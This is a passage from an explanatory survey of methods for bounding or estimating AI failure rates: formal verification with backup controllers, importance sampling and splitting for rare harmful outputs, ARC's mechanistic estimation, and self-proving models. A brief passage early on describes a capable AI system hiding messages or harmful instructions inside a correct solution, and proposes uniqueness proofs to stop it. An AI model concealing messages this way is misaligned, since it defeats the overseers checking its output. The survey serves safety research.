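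The proofs can cover short periods. In one design that Ammann describes, a simple backup controller stands by while an advanced AI system runs, say, a power grid. The verifier only has to show that for the next two steps or so, the backup could still bring the grid to safety. If the verifier can't show this, the backup takes over.

A capable system might also hide messages or harmful instructions in a correct solution. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The system can then only give that solution or decline to answer, which conveys at most one bit of information.

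Most of the criticism concerns the world model. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who attended the workshop where the proposal was drafted, argues in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that developers would still have to convince people that the world model matches reality. He would rather they spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* compares the proposal to the models structural engineers use to estimate tolerances for buildings and bridges.

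Ammann replies that a world model can be incomplete and still be sound. For example, it may predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving the exact value. She applies the same idea to a critic's objection that nobody can predict how harmful a virus is without simulating a whole body, molecule by molecule. She argues that we can guarantee a virus can't infect people by checking every protein it makes against every protein on the surface of human cells and showing that no pair would let it in. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies. It is a relaxation, with the same advantage and drawback as the relaxations in the transformer proofs.

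Nobody can prove that a world model covers the real world in the way that a relaxation can be proved to cover a network, whose parameters are all known. The chance of harm is at most the chance that the proof allows plus the chance that the world model is wrong. If a proof limits the chance of harm to one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, the total could be slightly over 1%, and a tighter proof would hardly change it. Ammann would therefore monitor the system in use and switch to the backup when observations don't match the model. She also points out that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that this one at least makes them explicit.

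The two sides disagree less about where such proofs could work. Ammann doesn't recommend the approach for chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. She considers it suitable for areas where the science is well understood, such as power grids and supply chains. Hatfield-Dodds agrees that it suits closed, well-understood areas, but objects when advocates justify it by citing the need for guarantees about AI in general. He also called the proposal "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. Another commenter thought this was unfair, because the proposal was less than a year old and had several funded projects under way.

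The main test so far is Safeguarded AI, a programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), and its plans have changed considerably. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do useful work under mathematical safety guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. ARIA later cancelled its plan to fund a team to develop specialised AI for this purpose. Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general-purpose models had improved so fast that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary skills anyway.

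Ammann now directs the programme. In *Safeguarded AI*, its revised plan of May 2026, she reports that the £18 million set aside for specialised AI has gone to open-source tools for writing and checking proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on gatekeepers is less likely than before. The programme runs until the end of 2027 and is focusing first on cybersecurity, where an earlier US military research programme showed that formally verified software can resist attack.

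Dalrymple's leading candidate for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall for infrastructure such as power grids and water systems. A firewall is ordinary software with an exact specification, so a proof can cover every message it might receive, including ones no tester would think of. It could block some of the ways an AI system, or a person using one, might cause a catastrophe, but it wouldn't guarantee anything about the AI system's own behaviour.

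## Estimating rare failures and checking single answers when no useful bound can be proved

Nobody can yet prove a useful bound on how often a large language model fails, but researchers can still estimate the failure rate. An estimate of the true rate doesn't have to count every uncertified input as a failure. For the transformers that find the largest number in a list, a test on 10,000 random lists would measure accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, with 95% confidence, while the accuracy bound from the cubic proof is more than four points too low.

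A proved upper bound on the failure rate may be far too high but can't be too low, whereas an estimate can be too low and is often zero for a rare failure. CountingProVe has a proved limit on how often its random choices lead to a false result. Most estimates of rare failures in language models have no such limit, because their accuracy depends on unproved assumptions about the model.

Estimating a probability p to within about 10% by plain sampling takes roughly 100/p runs, or 100 billion runs for a failure rate of one in a billion. At that failure rate, a tester limited to 65,536 runs will almost certainly see no failures.

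### Drawing inputs where failures are common

Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution, under which failures are more common, and corrects for the change. Let q(x) be the probability of input x under the new distribution. With a 0-or-1 loss,

failure rate under D = average of ℓ(x) · D(x) / q(x), with x drawn from q.

If q makes an input 5,000 times as common as under D, a failure on that input counts 1/5,000 as much. This weighting makes the estimated failure rate under D correct on average, provided that q can produce every failing input that D can.

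Suppose one request in 10,000 to an assistant is unusual. The assistant fails on 1% of unusual requests and never on ordinary ones, so its failure rate is one in a million. A tester who draws 10,000 requests from normal use gets about one unusual request and has a 99% chance of seeing no failure. If the tester instead makes half of the 10,000 requests unusual, about 50 of the 5,000 unusual ones fail. Each failure is weighted by the share of unusual requests in normal use divided by their share in the test, which is 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. The estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.0002 / 10,000, or one in a million, with a standard error of about 14% of that rate. Plain sampling would need about 50 million requests to be as precise.

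This works only if the tester has guessed correctly where the failures are. Suppose the assistant also fails on one ordinary request in 100,000, which raises the true rate to 11 in a million. In 95% of such tests, none of the 5,000 ordinary requests fails, so the estimate is still about one in a million, an eleventh of the true rate, and the tester sees no sign of a problem. In the other 5%, an ordinary request does fail, and it counts so heavily that the estimate jumps to about 200 in a million. The estimates average out to the true rate over many tests, but a tester usually runs only one.

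For language models, the new distribution can come from a second model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request when its answers are partly random. They draw answers from an altered model that gives harmful ones more often, then reweight them. Their estimates from 1,000 samples per request mostly agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. This comparison can't check rates far below one in 10,000, because the plain samples would rarely include a failure.

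### A test on small transformers

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, compared several methods in a setting where they could check the answers. They used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, trained on web text and code. The rare event was a model choosing one particular next token from a vocabulary of 48,262. They drew inputs from eight distributions, such as random hexadecimal strings, Spanish words and fragments of Python code, sampling each token independently.

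To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs from each distribution. They picked 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and limited each method to as much computation as 65,536 model runs.

Two of the methods use importance sampling. The simpler one still samples each input token independently, but it samples tokens that tend to raise the target token's score more often. It multiplies each token's probability by exp(s/T) and rescales the results to add up to 1. The value s is the token's average effect on the target's score, estimated from the model's gradients, and T controls how strongly the sampling is tilted towards tokens with high s.

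This misses tokens that raise the target's score only in combination. For example, if the target scores highly only when the last two input tokens are the same, no token looks helpful by itself. The second method therefore uses the target's score on the whole input in place of s. It can't draw from the resulting distribution directly, so it takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time.

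The other two methods run the model on ordinary inputs, record its internal values and extrapolate to estimate how often these would reach levels not seen in the sample. The simplest version assumes that the gap between the target's score and the highest score follows a normal distribution. Suppose the target scores 12 points below the highest on average, with a standard deviation of 2.4. The target wins only if the gap is at least five standard deviations smaller than average, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. If the standard deviation is really 2.2, the probability is about 12 times lower. The real gap may not follow a normal distribution that far from its average, and the sample contains no observations there to check.

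Quadratic logit decomposition (QLD) can estimate the probability of a target output that never appears in the sampled runs. It splits the model's final internal vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each run with the second part from every other. This turns 65,536 runs into 4.3 billion combinations, and the estimate is the share of them that produce the target. For example, suppose the model outputs the target only when both parts take unusual values, and each part does so once in 10,000 runs. Six or seven runs will have an unusual first part, and about as many will have an unusual second part. Pairing these parts gives about 43 combinations that produce the target, or one in 100 million, even if no real run had both. The estimate is right if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still depend on each other.

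Both importance sampling methods did better than QLD, and QLD did better than the normal distribution method. The normal distribution method was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token, which is about the best plain sampling could do on this budget. The simpler importance sampling method worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk worked better on the larger ones, where combinations of tokens probably matter more.

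Treating a single token as the catastrophe is unrealistic, because a developer could block that token. The tokens in real inputs also aren't independent. Wu and Hilton point out that longer behaviour can be defined precisely by asking another model a question about it, such as whether a piece of code contains a bug, but they didn't test this.

Extrapolation remains of interest because importance sampling has to find failing inputs. Suppose a model returns the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit code, and fails if the hash matches a chosen code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces that code, so importance sampling would return zero. Treating the hash as random gives an estimate of about 2⁻²⁵⁶ without finding such an input. Training a model to lower an importance sampling estimate also requires failing inputs, as adversarial training does.

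### Reaching a rare event in steps

Splitting methods break one very small probability into several larger ones. They need a score s that rises as an input gets closer to causing a failure, and a series of thresholds L₁ < L₂ < … < Lₖ, the last of which marks failure. Then

P(s ≥ Lₖ) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ | s ≥ L₁) × … × P(s ≥ Lₖ | s ≥ Lₖ₋₁),

where the vertical bar means "given that". The usual procedure has four steps:

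1. Draw a set of samples, and set the first threshold so that, say, a tenth of them pass.
2. Discard the others and replace them with copies of those that passed.
3. Move each copy by a random walk that never falls below the threshold, so that the copies spread out.
4. Raise the threshold and repeat until it reaches the failure level, then multiply the shares that passed.

Nine steps, each with a pass rate of 10%, give a probability of one in a billion. With 1,000 independent samples at each step, the standard error would be about 28% of that probability, and plain sampling would need about 12 billion runs for the same accuracy. In practice, the copies are not fully independent, and the random walk adds computation. The method also needs a score that rises as inputs get closer to causing a failure. If a model misbehaves only when its input contains the exact factors of RSA-2048, wrong factors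 may score no higher than any other input, so raising the threshold would not bring the samples closer to the failure.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies splitting to a model's internal values instead of its text. Its method, GA-AMLS, fits a distribution with fairly heavy tails to the internal values from ordinary inputs, then moves step by step towards values for which the target token scores highest. Some of these values may not correspond to any real input. The relaxations used in proofs also include impossible inputs, but those can only loosen the bound, whereas a poor fit in GA-AMLS can make the estimated failure rate too high or too low.

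*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a related idea while a model is writing. The method periodically moves more of the sampling budget to unfinished outputs that seem to be heading for the rare event, judging by the model's internal values. All the samples come from the original model, so the method doesn't require training a second one. On safety-related tasks with both small and large modern models, it gave more efficient and reliable estimates than plain sampling.

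### How to score an estimate

Parulekar and Liu repeated the test on small transformers, again with probabilities from 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁹. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because it found no input that produced them. QLD avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS estimates were closer to the truth on average, but their errors varied more from token to token.

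Importance sampling had looked better in the earlier test partly because of how Wu and Hilton scored the estimates. For a true probability p and an estimate e, their loss is p/e − ln(p/e) − 1, which is infinite when e is zero. To avoid this, they first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which someone estimating a real failure rate wouldn't have.

Parulekar and Liu's scoring rule stays finite without this adjustment. In its basic form, the loss is

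p^(α−2) × ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to e.

The small number ε keeps the loss finite at zero, and α controls how much worse it is to estimate too low than too high. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's loss. For a true probability of one in a billion and the values of ε used in the main comparison, the losses are about:

| | Estimate ten times too high | Estimate ten times too low | Estimate of zero |
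|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1.5 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 30 |
| α = 2 | 1.4 | 6.7 | 3,000 |

The best method depends on α. With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS came first on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. With α = 2, QLD beat GA-AMLS because QLD's errors were mostly overestimates. Parulekar and Liu suggest that QLD might therefore be preferable for auditing catastrophic risks. But a tendency to overestimate is much weaker than an upper bound, because the next estimate could still be too low.

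The "true" probabilities were also uncertain. A one-in-a-billion event happens about four times in 4.3 billion samples, so its measured probability has a standard error of about 48%. This makes the scores for the rarest tokens less reliable, although the methods' own errors varied much more than that. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence and say that the estimates don't certify safety.

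### Mixing ordinary and adversarial users

How often a chatbot causes harm also depends on how many of its users are trying to make it do so. If a fraction η of users are adversarial, the overall rate is

η × (rate for adversarial users) + (1 − η) × (rate for ordinary users).

This is a weighted sum with two cases, but the rates are estimates instead of proved limits. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats the second term as negligible. In its data, adversarial users succeeded in 5% to 25% of attempts, depending on the turn of the conversation. If one user in 1,000 is adversarial (η = 0.001), the overall rate is 0.005% to 0.025%, and it changes in proportion to η.

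Leaving out ordinary users is a strong assumption, though, because they are 99.9% of the population in this example. If the model did something harmful in one of every 10,000 turns with them, they would add 0.01 percentage points, about as much as the adversarial users.

Wang and colleagues used a splitting method to estimate the overall rate, and their best version differed from the reference rates by 2.6% on average. The reference rates came from a limited number of conversations and were uncertain by about 28% in either direction, so the error relative to the true rates could be much larger than 2.6%. On a second collection of adversarial prompts, the error was about 42%, but it fell to 2.9% after they recalibrated the method with labelled examples from that collection.

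They also prove that if no step overestimates its share on average, the chance that the final estimate is at least 20 times too high is at most 5%. This limit protects against false alarms but not against underestimates, since an estimate that is 20 times too low, or even zero, would also satisfy it.

### Estimating from the network's structure

ARC's simplest example of using a model's structure is a catastrophe that happens only when three conditions are all met, each of which is met on one in a million inputs. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸, and plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ inputs to see one catastrophe. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate the probability of each separately, with about 3 million inputs in total.

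ARC calls an account of this kind a heuristic explanation. It resembles a proof, but it can assume that two quantities are independent until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. It may also be as large as the network and as hard for people to read, since an algorithm, rather than a person, uses it to calculate the estimate.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it comes from the structure of the network and never assumes that untested inputs behave like tested ones. The term has no formal definition yet. Suppose a simple argument predicts that a network's average output is 0, but the network returns 1 on all 100 inputs tested, out of 2ⁿ. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate would be 100/2ⁿ, because the tests change the prediction only for those 100 inputs. If the network does always return 1, ARC expects that a short explanation of this exists, and the estimator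 would need that explanation to give the right answer.

The matching sampling principle is ARC's conjecture that such estimates can always do at least as well as sampling. Roughly, for every type of network there is a mechanistic estimator G, and for every choice of parameters θ there is an explanation π, not much longer than θ, that makes G competitive. With about as much computation as 1/ε² runs of the network, G should have an error no larger than the average of 1/ε² samples would typically have:

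(G(θ, π, ε) − average of M)² ≤ ε² × variance of M.

As written, this is too easy to satisfy, because the explanation could just contain the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator has to predict the average output over x for a randomly chosen c, and its squared error must be small on average over c:

E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

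A short explanation has no room for the answers to all these questions, so it has to describe something general about the network.

One of ARC's examples shows why the principle might hold. A circuit with 100 input bits returns 1 on 49% of inputs, although a simple argument predicts 50%. Detecting the difference by sampling takes about 10,000 runs. If the circuit ignores all but its first ten bits, the explanation can include this fact, and the estimator gets the exact answer from the 1,024 combinations of those bits. If the difference comes from correlations inside the circuit, the explanation can describe those instead.

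An estimator that only matches the accuracy of sampling is of little use for rare failures. If the probability of failure is 10⁻¹² and the budget is a million runs, the first inequality allows an error of 10⁻⁹, so an estimator that always returned zero would satisfy it. ARC hopes that a method that is never worse than sampling will be far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

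ARC proposes to find the explanation by building it up during training, as the structure forms, using about as much computation as training itself. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* gives a further reason to watch the training process. Most cryptographers believe that a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no one can learn anything from its code beyond what the program does. If a network's parameters were scrambled like that, studying them after training would be hopeless.

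### Wide networks with random parameters

ARC has found a more efficient way than sampling to estimate the average output of one kind of network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) study multi-layer perceptrons with random parameters, as before training, and normally distributed inputs. Their algorithm takes the parameters of a particular network and estimates its average output without running the network.

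It uses cumulants, numbers that summarise a probability distribution. The first cumulants are the averages, and the second are the variances and covariances. Higher ones measure how the distribution departs from a normal one, for which they are all zero. The algorithm, called cumulant propagation, works through the network layer by layer:

1. Start with the cumulants of the inputs, which are known exactly.
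2. When the network multiplies its values by a matrix of parameters, transform the cumulants accordingly.
3. When the network applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, approximate the new cumulants using polynomials.
4. At the last layer, return the average.

For example, if a ReLU's input is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, its average output is 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. A neuron in the next layer adds up many such outputs with random weights, so the sum is again nearly normal, and more closely so in wider networks. If the algorithm tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n neurons per layer, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/nᴷ.

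Wu and colleagues prove that, for small enough errors, the best version needs about n times less computation than sampling. The proof covers networks with a fixed number of layers and polynomial functions in place of ReLU. In experiments with ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, the algorithm's mean squared error was around 1,000 times lower than sampling's at the same number of FLOPs with two hidden layers, and 10 to 100 times lower with four. With eight hidden layers, the algorithm did worse than sampling when it tracked fourth-order cumulants. The current code often takes longer to run than sampling because nobody has optimised it.

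The advantage is larger for rare events. One test estimated the probability that a value in the last layer exceeded 3, using about as much computation as 5,695 samples. For events with a probability of around one in 570,000, the algorithm's typical error was under 30%. It was more accurate than every other method in the test for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million. The calculation estimates how far small errors cancel, whereas a proof has to allow for the possibility that they all add up.

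### What works for trained networks

QLD and GA-AMLS give estimates for trained transformers, but both start from samples of the model's behaviour. Cumulant propagation relies on random parameters. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that training can make particular higher-order cumulants important, which the algorithm would leave out. An explanation would have to identify these cumulants and be updated at each training step.

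In 2025, ARC reported partial progress on a network with one very wide hidden layer, where training changes only the last layer of parameters. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random network twice as wide. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the small network's parameters stopped being random during training.

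These cases are still very limited. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that ARC doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial problem in which an estimator has to use structure of this kind. Paul Christiano gives a practical example in *Returning to ARC* (2026). If someone gives OpenAI's GPT-5.6 maths problems generated from a simple distribution, they can measure how often it solves them, but nobody can predict that rate from how the model works.

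Christiano thinks ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. He considers it very likely that everything a network does has a good explanation, but less than 50% likely that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network. He puts ARC's chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%. If the plan is going to fail, he thinks there is a good chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.

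### New evidence can overturn an estimate

Unlike a proof, even a successful heuristic explanation would not guarantee a limit on the probability of failure. In the example with three conditions, suppose someone has proved that each is met at most once in a million inputs. The probability that all three are met is then also at most one in a million, however they depend on each other. The heuristic estimate, 10⁻¹⁸, is a trillion times lower. If someone later discovers that the second and third conditions are both met in 1% of the cases where the first is, the true probability is 10⁻⁸, which is 10 billion times the estimate but still well below the proved limit.

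A proved bound remains true after more work yields a better one, but more work on an explanation can raise or lower its estimate. ARC accepts that individual heuristic arguments can be wrong and expects that a better argument will explain each failure, but someone who relies on an estimate today may not have that better argument yet.

ARC doesn't require its estimator to check that an explanation is true, so a false explanation could make an estimate wrong, whereas it could only weaken the bounds for the small transformers. ARC thinks this risk is acceptable if the process that builds explanations during training is accurate on average.

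### Answers that come with a proof

A user can't tell from a low failure rate, whether proved or estimated, if a particular answer is right. For some tasks, a model can supply a proof along with each answer. *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness* (Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2025) introduces Self-Proving models, which try to prove to a fixed checking program, the verifier, that their answers are correct.

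Finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers is a simple example. For 212 and 159, the answer is 53. The model returns 53 together with two whole numbers, 1 and −1, and the verifier checks that:

- 53 divides both 212 and 159
- 1 × 212 + (−1) × 159 = 53.

The first check shows that 53 is a common divisor. The second shows that no common divisor is larger, because any number that divides both 212 and 159 must also divide 53. An answer of 1 would pass the first check but always fail the second, because every integer combination of 212 and 159 is a multiple of 53. The verifier can run both checks without any information about the network that produced the answer.

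More complicated proofs can be conversations in which the verifier asks random questions and the model has to answer them consistently. If a wrong answer has at most a one-half chance of surviving each round, its chance of surviving 30 rounds is below one in a billion.

The guarantee has two parts. The first is a worst-case guarantee that, for every input and every model, the verifier accepts a wrong answer with at most a small, known probability, which is zero in the divisor example. This follows from a proof about the verifier, which is a short program. The second part is about the model and holds only on average. For inputs drawn from a stated distribution, the model will, with high probability, give a correct answer and get the verifier to accept it.

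If the input distribution changes, the model may fail to prove its answers much more often. A model trained on small numbers might rarely succeed with large ones. The user then gets fewer accepted answers, but a wrong divisor still can't pass. Even someone who sent only the inputs the model handles worst could only cause more rejections.

Amit and colleagues use two main methods to train models to prove their answers to a verifier. The model can learn from examples of proofs that the verifier accepted, or it can produce its own proofs and learn from which ones the verifier accepts. They tested both methods on small transformers that compute greatest common divisors. The models proved their answers more often when the examples included the intermediate steps of Euclid's algorithm, the standard method for this calculation.

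The approach works only for tasks where someone can define a correct answer exactly and write a verifier for it. Much of mathematics and some software qualify, but nobody has such a verifier for medical advice or most of what people ask a chatbot. Rejecting an answer can also harm a user who needs one immediately.

Where a verifier exists, ordinary testing is enough to measure how often the model succeeds. If the verifier accepts 9,500 answers out of 10,000, the success rate on the tested distribution is between about 94.6% and 95.4%, with 95% confidence. The tester doesn't need to know the right answers or find the rare inputs where the model is wrong, because the verifier checks every answer when the model is in use.
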